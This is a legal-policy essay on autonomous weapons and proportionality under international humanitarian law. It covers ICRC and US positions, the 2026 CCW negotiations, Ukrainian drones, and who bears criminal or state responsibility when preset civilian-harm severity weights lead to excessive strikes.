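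The treaty also does not say to whom the excessive harm must become apparent. If nobody is watching the weapon, an army might argue that the harm became apparent to no one, so the duty never arose. The ICRC's position rules out most of this argument. It says attackers must gather information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack, and that instructions issued in advance are not a sufficient precaution on their own. This counts against any proposal in which people set the values and then stop paying attention.

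Defenders of autonomous weapons can point out that nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and the law does not prohibit artillery. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so calling a weapon back may not be feasible if the enemy is jamming its communications. The ICRC replies that the attacker chose the weapon. If the attacker could feasibly have used one that let a person intervene, the law may have required it. This reply is good when a remotely piloted drone could have done the same job, but weaker when the only alternative was an artillery barrage that would have endangered more people.

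### When the attack begins

Lawyers disagree about whether an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it or when something triggers a strike. The ICRC holds that each engagement is a separate attack that begins at activation. It reasons that people have to make the legal assessments and, with such a weapon, can make them only before activating it. It also points to the 1996 treaty rules on landmines, under which several of the usual rules on attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

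When an attack begins affects how long the duty to cancel it lasts. If it began only when the weapon was triggered, an army would have perhaps a second to call it off. If it begins when the weapon is activated, the duty covers the whole time the weapon is searching for targets.

The ICRC's view also makes the first judgement much harder. The user does not know which object will trigger a strike, or where or when, and so must be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, taking into account reasonably foreseeable changes.

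Suppose a commander wants to send a weapon to find tanks in a rural district and would accept up to two civilian deaths for each tank. These invented figures describe the places where the weapon might find a tank.

| Where and when the weapon finds a tank | Chance | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Open field, before dawn | 70% | 0 |
| Road, before dawn | 20% | 1 |
| Village street, after the market opens | 10% | 8 |

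On average, a strike would kill one civilian, which is within the commander's limit. But under the ICRC's test, the commander cannot rely on this average, because a strike in the village would kill eight. The commander could exclude the village from the search area or set the weapon to shut down before the market opens. The worst remaining strike would then kill one person.

The commander could also give the weapon a casualty limit of two and rely on it to hold fire in the village. This would work only if the weapon counted people reliably. If it failed to notice a crowd one time in five, a strike that killed eight people would still be foreseeable. The ICRC accepts that technical safeguards matter but says having them does not in itself fulfil the duty to take precautions.

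Many states judge military advantage across an attack as a whole, which could let the commander set the harmless strikes against the harmful one. The ICRC would allow several strikes to be considered together only if they were related, for example because they were meant to destroy the radars of a single air-defence system, and only if the attack as a whole was a finite event with defined limits. Strikes on tanks that a weapon happens to find over several hours would not normally qualify, so each would need to be justified by its own military advantage.

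### The limits proposed by the ICRC

Few commanders could examine every possible strike in a city over several days. The ICRC proposes reducing the number of possible strikes. It published its proposals in October 2025 and reissued them that December with an executive summary and editorial changes.

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects users cannot understand, predict and explain. It says this is likely to include some swarms, as well as weapons that use machine learning, especially if their behaviour can change after activation. A weapon trained to score harm from human ratings might fall under the ban even if its training ended before launch. A commander who can't predict how it will score a burn can't check in advance which strikes it will approve. A printed table of severity weights would be easier to check, although the weapon might still miscount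 the people near the target.

The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier can become protected from attack within seconds by surrendering or being wounded, and a sensor may not be able to tell a soldier who is laying down a rifle from one who is about to fire it. This argument is mostly about who may be attacked, not about proportionality, but it too is based on the concern that a judgement made at activation may be wrong by the time of the strike.

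Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank will probably remain a military target throughout the day, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry civilians in the afternoon. The military advantage of destroying the tank is less stable than its status as a target, and the ICRC notes that this advantage can differ between identical objects as the wider battle changes.

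The treaty would also limit how long a weapon could operate, how large an area it could search and how many strikes it could make. Users would have to be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon as far as feasible. Where this was not feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or neutralise itself. Nobody could use it where civilians or civilian objects were present.

That last restriction would make severity weights almost unnecessary, because there would be hardly any civilian harm to weigh. The ICRC therefore accepts that a judgement made before activation can be enough only when there is very little to judge. The proportionality rule is less strict, since it permits attacks expected to harm some civilians. The ICRC argues that its limits are based on existing law but acknowledges that states disagree about what that law requires. A government could reasonably reply that a commander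 can also foresee the possible strikes on a short stretch of road with two farmhouses beside it.

### The American position

The United States also holds that people must make the legal judgement, but it accepts fewer fixed limits. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual says that the rules on distinction and proportionality bind people, not weapons, so a weapon does not have to make a legal determination even if it selects its own targets. The manual adds that people who use more autonomous weapons may need to take more precautions, such as monitoring the weapon or making it shut down after a set time.

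Under the January 2023 version of the department's Directive 3000.09, a weapon's design must let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon cannot complete its attacks within the time and area its users intended, it must stop or ask for further instructions. The directive does not set a maximum time or area. American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation.

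On this view, a table of values inside a weapon is a feature that the commander must take into account, like the size of the warhead, rather than a legal judgement. This helps to explain how values fixed months earlier could be used lawfully. Suppose Winter's team has programmed a weapon to accept up to four civilian deaths when it destroys an ammunition truck. When a commander sends the weapon to a particular road in October, the commander, not the team, decides that four deaths would be acceptable there.

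But this works only if the commander knows about the figure and agrees with it for that mission. An officer who knows only that lawyers have approved the software has reason to trust the weapon but has not judged the attack. The officer must also be able to lower the limit, or leave the weapon behind, if four deaths would be too many. Winter wanted fixed values partly so that civilians' safety would not depend on who was in command. If the law requires each commander to reconsider the values, some of that uniformity is lost. An army could preserve much of it by letting commanders lower the limit but not raise it.

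The American rule does not specify how much a commander must know before launching. A commander who sends a weapon to search a city for a week has made a human judgement, though a poorly informed one. The principle that duties bind persons does not determine whether that judgement is good enough. The ICRC's proposals are more useful here because they identify the facts that make a judgement unreliable, such as a long mission or a large area.

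### What governments agreed in 2026

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's group of governmental experts adopted a report containing elements of a possible international agreement.

The draft that the group considered at its last session required human judgement and control and listed specific measures to implement this. As the ICRC explains in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft also prohibited using these weapons where their effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. This prohibition is close to the ICRC's test of examining every possible strike. But the draft did not ban weapons that target people, and it no longer contained a provision, present in December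 2025, that restricted targets to objects that are military by nature.

Governments differ in how they read the adopted report's references to control and human judgement. In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye says that these references create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a commander's judgement when activating the weapon could be enough, provided the army still met its existing duty to call off an attack that turned out to be excessive. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes that the report does not fully reflect the progress governments had made, but gives them enough of a basis to negotiate a treaty.

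The report's definition of an autonomous weapon creates a further difficulty because it covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network, the sensor that finds a target, the computer that confirms it and the weapon that fires may change with the circumstances. A commander who activated such a network might not know which sensor would count the civilians near a target, and so could not know how accurate the count would be.

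The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ran past its planned end on 20 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered the subject, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The proposal failed because any country could block a decision.

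On 21 November, the conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. Governments will decide later whether the instrument should be binding. Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement. Campaigners told the Associated Press that it merely postponed the problem (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026).

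The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. That is far more than the 22 that supported a ban in 2018, though a binding agreement need not be a ban. States still seem unlikely to agree on common values for civilian harm, as Winter hopes they might, when they could not even agree to negotiate about the weapons. For now, armies have to work out from existing law how long before an attack a commander may make the judgement.

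### Ukrainian drones in a chosen area

Ukraine has reportedly used autonomous weapons that contained no values for civilian harm. In October 2023, New Scientist reported that Saker Scout drones were finding and attacking Russian targets without human oversight. Their developer said that the software could recognise 64 types of military equipment, such as tanks, and that the army had used the autonomous mode on a small scale. In November 2026, ABC News reported that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike independently had been deployed in only some instances.

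People chose the area and time, and sent the drones to attack whatever they identified there. That choice was the only human judgement. Recognising a tank does not show who is sheltering in the house beside it, and the drones made no proportionality assessment. Omitting the assessment has the same effect as giving every civilian harm a weight of zero, because such a drone would attack a tank outside a crowded shelter as readily as one in an empty field.

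The attacks could still be lawful. If a commander chose an area of open ground that civilians had left, and the drone searched it only until its battery ran low, the expected civilian harm could be close to zero. The American position would allow this. The mission would also meet most of the ICRC's proposed limits if the drone attacked only equipment that was military by nature, and if a person could deactivate it or it would neutralise itself.

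The same drone would be much harder to justify in a village. Some civilians have stayed in towns and villages near the front throughout the war. A commander who knew this would have to decide whether the harm from a strike beside an occupied house would be excessive. If so, the commander could not send the drone there, however likely it was to find a tank in a field instead. The type of vehicle the weapon targets matters too. The ICRC warns that a weapon looking for utility trucks used by soldiers might attack similar trucks carrying civilians trying to escape.

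In such a village, even a crude casualty limit could save lives if the drone could detect people. Preset values seem better when the alternative is a drone that ignores civilians than when it is a careful commander. With preset values, commanders would also keep their own duty, since they would still have to choose the area and time.

A family might drive into the area ten minutes after launch. An operator with a working video link would see the car and might have to call the drone back. If the enemy had jammed the link, nobody would know the family was there. The lawfulness of the attack would then depend on whether the commander should have foreseen that civilians might arrive, and on what other weapons were available. Gunners shelling the same field could not have recalled their shells either, but the shells would have landed within a minute or two, leaving much less time for a car to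 appear.

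## Who is responsible in law for the values chosen

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon may rely on severity weights that somebody else chose years earlier. If bad weights lead to civilian harm, the law applies different rules to the state, the commander and the people who worked on the weapon before the war. A hypothetical case shows what each rule covers.

In peacetime, a defence ministry approves a table that counts a death as 1 and the loss of a limb as 0.02. A private contractor codes the table into a weapon, and a military lawyer clears the weapon. Four years later the country is at war with a neighbour. A commander sends the weapon to search a road for army vehicles, and it finds a supply truck parked beside a crowded market. The software scores the military advantage of destroying the truck at 1, and the excessiveness threshold is 2.

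| Harm | Expected number | Ministry's weight | Weighted harm | Higher weight | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of a limb | 30 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Total | | | 1.6 | | 7 |

The weapon attacks, and the forecast proves correct. Any weight above about 0.033 for a lost limb would have stopped the strike. Even the low Global Burden of Disease weight for a treated lost arm, 0.039, would have brought the total to 2.17.

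This example assumes that both countries have joined Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), and that a court would call this harm clearly excessive for one truck. Nothing malfunctioned in this strike. We can compare it with a second strike, in which the ministry had chosen 0.2 but a faulty sensor missed the crowd.

### The state

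Under the law of state responsibility, a state can be responsible for breaking an international obligation even if no individual is guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes each party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and requires it to pay compensation if the case demands it. The commander belongs to the armed forces, so the launch is an act of the state, even though a private company wrote the code and the official who approved the 0.02 may have retired.

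The neighbouring country would have to show that the strike broke the proportionality rule. The weapon's log would help, because it records that the software predicted thirty people would lose a limb. The ministry might reply that the harm was within its own threshold. That reply should fail, since the test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded, and a government cannot change the rule by approving a table. The ministry would have a better chance if the strike had maimed four people instead of thirty. Judges would then have to decide whether the weight the ministry gave to those injuries fell outside the range of reasonable opinion, and experts' answers about acceptable deaths suggest that this range is wide.

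*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) also approaches military AI through state responsibility, while accepting that some of the technology creates conceptual hurdles for individual responsibility. The hurdles for a claim against a state are mostly practical. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the people injured cannot sue there. They would also struggle to sue a foreign state in their own courts because of state immunity. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany in Italian courts.

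Suing the contractor could be just as difficult. *Mind the Gap* (2015), published by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, reports significant hurdles to personal accountability under both civil and criminal law. In the United States, for example, the Supreme Court held in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor passed on any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A company that coded 0.02 exactly as the ministry ordered would fit this defence almost perfectly.

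### The lawyer who cleared the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol was adopted in 1977, when no weapon contained severity weights, and the article does not mention them.

Reviewers have traditionally asked whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes superfluous injury, and whether soldiers can aim it at a particular military target. They could leave proportionality to the commander, because it depends on the circumstances of each attack. If the ministry's lawyer followed this practice and checked the warhead and the sensors but not the table, that would have been reasonable for an ordinary bomb. But the ministry had already built part of the proportionality judgement into this weapon's software, so the lawyer would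 have left out a feature that determined which attacks the weapon would make.

The ICRC says a reviewer must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected circumstances of use, and understand it well enough to anticipate how it will operate. The ICRC does not discuss severity weights, but a reviewer would struggle to meet its test without examining them. If the army expects to use the weapon on roads through towns, a lawyer who has not seen the 0.02 cannot anticipate which strikes the weapon will carry out there.

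No lawyer can decide in advance what will be excessive in every future attack, but the reviewing lawyer only needs to find out whether the weights would produce unlawful strikes in ordinary use. The lawyer could run the software on several hundred simulated attacks and read the ones it approved. A strike that destroyed a supply truck and caused thirty people to lose a limb would be easy to spot. The lawyer could then refuse clearance or restrict the weapon to areas without civilians.

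The ICRC also says that a state must conduct a new review if a modification alters how a weapon works or what effects it has. Lowering a weight from 0.2 to 0.02 in a routine software update should therefore require a new review, because it would change which strikes the weapon makes. Retraining a model on new human ratings could have the same effect, but there might then be no printed weight to inspect, and the lawyer would have to rely on tests.

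If the lawyer never looked at the weights, the state may have breached Article 36 before the strike. But the Rome Statute does not make a careless weapons review a crime. States do not have to publish their reviews, so the neighbouring country might never learn what the lawyer had checked.

### The commander and the value judgement

The obvious suspect is the commander, who launched the attack. The relevant war crime is in Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute. Under the ICC's *Elements of Crimes*, which states adopted to help the judges apply the statute, a prosecutor must prove that the accused launched an attack that would cause civilian harm "clearly excessive in relation to the concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated", and knew that it would. The attack must also be connected with an international armed conflict, so the provision does not cover civil wars.

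This is harder to prove than a breach of the proportionality rule itself, which covers any excessive harm that an attacker should have expected. The word "overall" can also help the defence because, under a note in the *Elements of Crimes*, the advantage may arise at another time or place, provided the accused could foresee it.

The main difficulty is the knowledge requirement. Many crimes involve a value judgement, such as whether treatment was "inhumane" or pain was "severe". For these, the general introduction to the ICC's Elements of Crimes says "it is not necessary that the perpetrator personally completed a particular value judgement", so a torturer cannot escape conviction by saying that the pain seemed mild. Note 37 makes an exception for disproportionate attacks, where the knowledge element "requires that the perpetrator make the value judgement as described therein". The prosecutor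 must therefore prove that the accused knew how much harm the attack would do and judged that harm to be clearly excessive.

In the invented case, nobody did both. The commander knew that the weapon had passed its legal review and would check proportionality, but nobody had mentioned the weights.

| Person | Launched the attack? | Knew the weight was 0.02? | Knew this strike would maim thirty people? |
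|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry official | No | Yes | No |
| Contractor's programmer | No | Yes | No |
| Lawyer | No | No | No |
| Commander | Yes | No | No |

On a strict reading of note 37, neither the official nor the commander is guilty. The official made a value judgement about lost limbs in general, four years before anyone knew of this truck. The commander decided to attack without weighing the thirty injuries.

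The verdict could change if the weapon had sent its forecast to the commander's screen and waited for approval. A commander who saw the figure, thought it outrageous and approved the strike anyway would be guilty. The case is harder if the commander sincerely found the figure acceptable. Under the second sentence of note 37, an evaluation of the judgement must rest on "the requisite information available to the perpetrator at the time". This suggests that judges may assess the commander's judgement and need not accept whatever the commander claims to have believed. They may also infer knowledge from the facts, and a screen showing thirty lost limbs would be strong evidence of it, whereas without the screen they would have little from which to infer it.

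A commander might instead have suspected that the weights were bad and launched the weapon without asking. That would be reckless, but recklessness is probably not enough to convict someone at the ICC. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires both intent and knowledge, and that the court confirmed this strict reading in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. It adds that Marta Bo, a legal scholar who studies criminal responsibility for autonomous weapons, believes this strictness entrenches a "responsibility gap".

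Other courts may be less strict. Crootof (2016) says in *War Torts* that war crimes generally require a wilful act, which a prosecutor can prove by showing either intent or recklessness, depending on the violation. But Additional Protocol I's own criminal provision on disproportionate attacks still requires knowledge that the harm will be excessive, though not "clearly" excessive.

The commander's position would get worse with each strike. Reports of the amputations would come in after the first attack, and by the tenth the commander would know what the weapon does beside a market. Heller similarly argues that an operator who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably can hardly plead ignorance. Ignorance would be an even weaker excuse here, because this weapon is predictable and, with these settings, will accept thirty lost limbs for a supply truck every time.

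Note 37 also has the perverse effect of making officials and commanders harder to convict if they care less than most people about civilian injuries. Someone who believes that such injuries hardly matter will rarely judge them to be clearly excessive, and so will rarely have the knowledge that the crime requires. Judges can limit this effect by refusing to believe implausible claims, but they cannot convict an official for sincerely placing too low a value on injuries.

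### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Command responsibility allows a court to convict a superior who failed to control the forces that committed a crime. Article 28(a) of the Rome Statute covers crimes by forces under a commander's effective control that occur "as a result of his or her failure to exercise control properly". *Separate Opinion of Judge Kuniko Ozaki* (2016) examines those words in the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia commander whose conviction appeal judges overturned in 2018.

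Spadaro argues in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that superior responsibility does not cover an autonomous weapon as if it were one of the commander's forces, because the doctrine requires a relationship between people, and controlling a weapon is a different kind of control. According to Heller, most scholars agree, though they accept that a general may be responsible for a soldier who commits a war crime with such a weapon. In the invented case, however, the commander who launched the weapon probably committed no crime, so the general above that commander had no crime to prevent or punish.

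Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, take the opposite view. They would treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" and let courts count developers, procurement officers and others in the chain of decisions as commanders. This could expose both the ministry official and the contractor to prosecution.

Even so, treating the weapon as a subordinate suits a weapon that departs from its instructions better than one that follows bad ones. A superior must prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, and the crime here requires knowledge that the harm is clearly excessive. If a court treated the software's calculation as the weapon's state of mind, it would find a harm of 1.6, below the threshold of 2. That calculation would count as a belief that the strike was proportionate, because the ministry had set the numbers that way.

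### The programmers

In *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* (2021), published three years after he proposed preset values, Winter cites Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack's observation that as a weapon becomes more autonomous, its operator has less control in the field and its software developers have more. This is a reason to hold developers responsible, but criminal law makes this difficult in three ways.

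Timing is one obstacle to prosecuting the contractor's programmer, who finished work four years before the strike, when there was no attack to contribute to. Intent is another, because the programmer wanted to meet a specification and gained nothing from anyone's injuries. The prosecutor must also connect the crime with an armed conflict, and the country was at peace when the programmer entered the value 0.02.

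A prosecutor could reply that the crime is the later strike, which took place during a war, and that an accomplice can help before a crime begins. McFarland compares developers to the businessmen who supplied the Nazis with Zyklon B, a poison gas. But a British military court convicted two of those suppliers in 1946 after hearing evidence that they knew the SS was using the gas to kill people. The programmer knew only that some future commander might use the weapon near civilians.

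These difficulties would shrink if the contractor kept updating the software during the war. If the programmer installed the 0.02 in the third month of fighting, after reading reports of earlier strikes, the act would be clearly connected with the conflict, and there would be much better evidence of what the programmer knew. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) argues that international law should intervene earlier, because defence contractors' decisions shape a conflict long before it starts. Approving a table of severity weights in peacetime is a good example of such a decision.

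Winter considers several ways to prosecute a developer. A programmer who deliberately programmed a weapon to attack civilians would be guilty under the ordinary rules, but few programmers have any reason to do that, and their colleagues would probably notice. The Rome Statute also covers someone who commits a crime "through another person", even if that person is innocent. This would cover a ministry official who chose 0.02 so that unsuspecting commanders would maim civilians, but not one who merely undervalued limbs.

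Winter also thinks programmers will rarely be liable for aiding and abetting, because an early judgment of the Yugoslavia tribunal required acts "specifically directed" at helping a particular crime. That conclusion is too hasty, because the tribunal's appeal judges rejected the requirement in 2014. Under the Rome Statute, however, an accomplice who aids a crime must act for the purpose of facilitating it, which would usually protect the programmer from liability.

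#### Winter's proposal of joint criminal enterprise

Winter prefers joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine the Yugoslavia tribunal used against people who took part in a shared criminal plan. Under its extended form, a participant is also responsible for a crime outside the plan if that crime was a natural and foreseeable consequence of the plan, and the participant knew it was possible and made a significant contribution to the plan anyway. For example, a person who helps to drive an ethnic group from a town at gunpoint may be responsible for murders that others commit during the expulsion.

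A prosecutor using this doctrine would not have to prove that the programmer wanted civilians to suffer. Winter would presume that military programmers can foresee violations by the weapons they work on, and that commercial programmers whose general-purpose code ends up in a weapon cannot. For defence contractors, he would decide case by case. Whether a programmer was actually aware of the risk would depend on the task. Somebody who wrote the navigation software would seldom know of it, but somebody who coded the estimate of civilian harm would probably know the estimate's weaknesses.

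The doctrine does not fit the invented case, because the shared plan must itself be criminal. Winter says that a lawful plan that goes wrong is not enough. The ministry, the contractor and the army planned to equip the country for war, which is lawful. Winter overlooks this requirement when he describes military programmers' common purpose as preparing to fight enemy forces. His argument would be much stronger if the government had planned to expel the neighbour's people from its border towns and the contractor had knowingly helped.

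Even then, Winter acknowledges two further obstacles. Somebody else must be guilty of the further crime, so if the commander were innocent, the programmer would not be liable either. The ICC also does not accept the extended form of the doctrine.

Bo observes in *Are Programmers in or out of Control* that people currently tend to hold the users of autonomous systems responsible, not the developers. She gives the example of an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The criminal investigation of Uber ended in March 2019, and prosecutors later charged the safety driver. Prosecutors who took the same approach to the market strike would look first at the commander, who knew less about the weights than the official or the programmer did.

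### Whether there is a responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that it is unethical to send sophisticated autonomous systems to war unless somebody can answer for what they do. Human Rights Watch concludes that direct criminal responsibility and command responsibility would both have gaps. Many people contribute to an autonomous weapon, and each could blame the others.

Heller replies that having many contributors may make a conviction more likely, because only one of them needs to have had the necessary knowledge. He imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills several policemen. The officer who launched it did not know about the flaw, but the programmer who tested it did, so Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. That charge is an awkward fit because it normally requires a guilty principal. Charging the programmer with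 committing the crime through the innocent officer might fit better, if the prosecutor could prove intent.

Heller accepts that some errors will leave nobody criminally responsible, but he denies that this is unique to autonomous weapons. Wind may blow bombs aimed at a base into a nearby neighbourhood. A gunner may fire a missile at a depot with a few civilians beside it, and dozens more may arrive while the missile is in flight. A soldier may honestly mistake an ambulance for a tank. None of the attackers is guilty of a war crime, even if the soldier's mistake was grossly negligent. For Heller, this gap in criminal responsibility is an argument against autonomous weapons only if they make such errors more often than people do.

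*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, agrees that human warfare already has an accountability gap but rejects the view that it is inevitable. It also questions whether this gap can be cleanly compared with the one for autonomous weapons, because those weapons operate alongside decision-support systems and crewed vehicles, so it is hard to tell what deserves the credit or blame for a strike.

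Heller's argument is persuasive for the strike in which a sensor missed the crowd, because that was an accident and a human lookout might have missed the crowd too. It is less persuasive for the strike in which the weapon detected the people, predicted their injuries correctly and attacked because the ministry had given those injuries a weight of only 0.02. The closest human equivalent would be an army instructing its officers, in a manual, to ignore lost limbs. But an officer following that manual would still have to look at the market and decide whether to fire, and a court could examine that decision, whereas nobody made such a decision about the market when the autonomous weapon attacked.

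*Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022) draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford's distinction among genuine accidents, systemic harm that comes from an army's rules, training and procedures, and harm that an army foresees and accepts as a military necessity. Crawford argues that armies tend to blame a few bad soldiers for harm that their own institutions caused. In her terms, the missed crowd was an accident, while the 0.02 was part of the system. Devitt fears that the public will want to punish operators after such incidents, while the people who build and maintain the decision systems escape scrutiny.

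### Liability without fault

Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, agrees that there is a gap but does not want to fill it with criminal convictions, because a conviction is a judgment that a person has done something morally wrong. An autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and in her view nobody should go to prison for that. She proposes "war torts", under which a state would have to pay for serious violations of humanitarian law by its autonomous weapons, without proof that any person was at fault.

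Liability without fault would make the most difference when a weapon malfunctions. If nobody could have foreseen that the sensor would fail to detect a crowd, the state may not have broken the proportionality rule, and the victims would get nothing under ordinary state responsibility. Liability without fault could still compensate them.

Crootof's proposal adds less when a bad value causes the harm. The software predicted the thirty lost limbs, so the harm was expected and ordinary state responsibility already applies. The victims would still have to persuade a tribunal that the harm was excessive, because a proportionate strike is not a violation. The proposal would spare them from proving that the official or the commander was careless, which is not the hardest part of their case.

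| Approach | The weight of 0.02 | The sensor that missed the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | Applies if the expected harm was excessive | Applies only if the state should have foreseen the error or neglected a feasible precaution |
| Article 36 review | Could prevent the strike if the reviewer examines the weights | Could prevent the strike if tests reveal the fault |
| War crime by the commander | Applies only if the commander knew of the harm and judged it clearly excessive | Does not apply to an honest mistake |
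| Command responsibility | Applies only if a human subordinate committed a crime | The same |
| "Digital subordinates" | Doubtful, since the weapon followed its instructions | More promising, if the superior should have known about the fault |
| Joint criminal enterprise | Applies only within a criminal plan, and if somebody else is guilty of the strike | The same |
| War torts | Apply if the strike was a serious violation | Apply even if nobody was at fault |

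A broader rule could make the state pay for every civilian its autonomous weapons injure, whether or not the strike was lawful. The victims at the market would not have to prove that their injuries were excessive. The rule would also give the ministry a financial reason to reconsider its table. If compensation for a lost limb were a fifth of that for a death, a ministry that counted the limb as 0.02 of a death would be underestimating its relative cost by a factor of ten. But a rich country might pay without changing the table, and payment would not make an excessive strike lawful.

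### Records of who chose which value

Autonomous weapons can leave better evidence than soldiers do. Heller cites a 2022 report by Bo, Laura Bruun and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which identifies logs, digital trails and auditable algorithms as possible aids to investigators. A log could show that the weapon predicted thirty lost limbs, multiplied that number by 0.02 and fired, but not who chose the 0.02 or why.

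*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in AI systems generally, including autonomous weapons. Current technical protocols can show that a system had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether someone with proper authority gave that permission. Blycha and colleagues call this the "legal attribution gap". They propose registering each AI system, linking it to an identified legal person, and attaching machine-readable legal instruments that software checks when the system acts.

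For each severity weight, a ministry could record who proposed it, who approved it, which alternatives they considered, what reasons they gave and how the weapon behaved in tests. If the record showed that an official chose 0.02 for a lost limb after misunderstanding the scale in a medical survey, that would be evidence of incompetence. If it showed that the official first tried 0.2, found that the weapon rejected too many targets in towns, and lowered the weight until the weapon approved them, a court would have evidence that the ministry knew how the lower weight would affect civilians and wanted that result.

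The record would also help investigators judge the responsibility of the lawyer and the programmer. It could show whether the lawyer had reviewed the version that the army used, or an earlier one with a weight of 0.2. If the programmer had warned that the weapon would attack beside crowded markets, the warning would protect the programmer and make it much harder for the official to claim ignorance. An official who knows that investigators may read the file has a reason to choose more carefully, but also to write down as little as possible. The ministry would therefore have to forbid the use of any weight without a recorded explanation.

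A signed record of the values could change the commander's position most. A weight of 0.02 means little to someone reading a settings page, but the software could translate it into a sentence: "This weapon will attack a supply truck if the expected harm is no more than 100 lost limbs and no deaths." The ministry's figures imply that limit, since 100 multiplied by 0.02 is 2, the threshold. If the commander had to read and sign that sentence before each mission, the person who launched the attack would also have considered the values behind it. A commander who signed it and sent the weapon down a road past a market could no longer claim that the judgement was entirely somebody else's. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the commander knew enough about the market and judged the harm clearly excessive, but the signed sentence would be much better evidence than a certificate that the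 weapon had passed its review.

A file recording who chose the values would not help the victims if the ministry classified it and no court could obtain it. If a government feared that the enemy would exploit published weights, it could keep them secret from the public but give them to an independent investigator after a strike. A complete file would show the investigator who decided that a limb counted for 0.02 and what they knew at the time, but not what a limb should count for.
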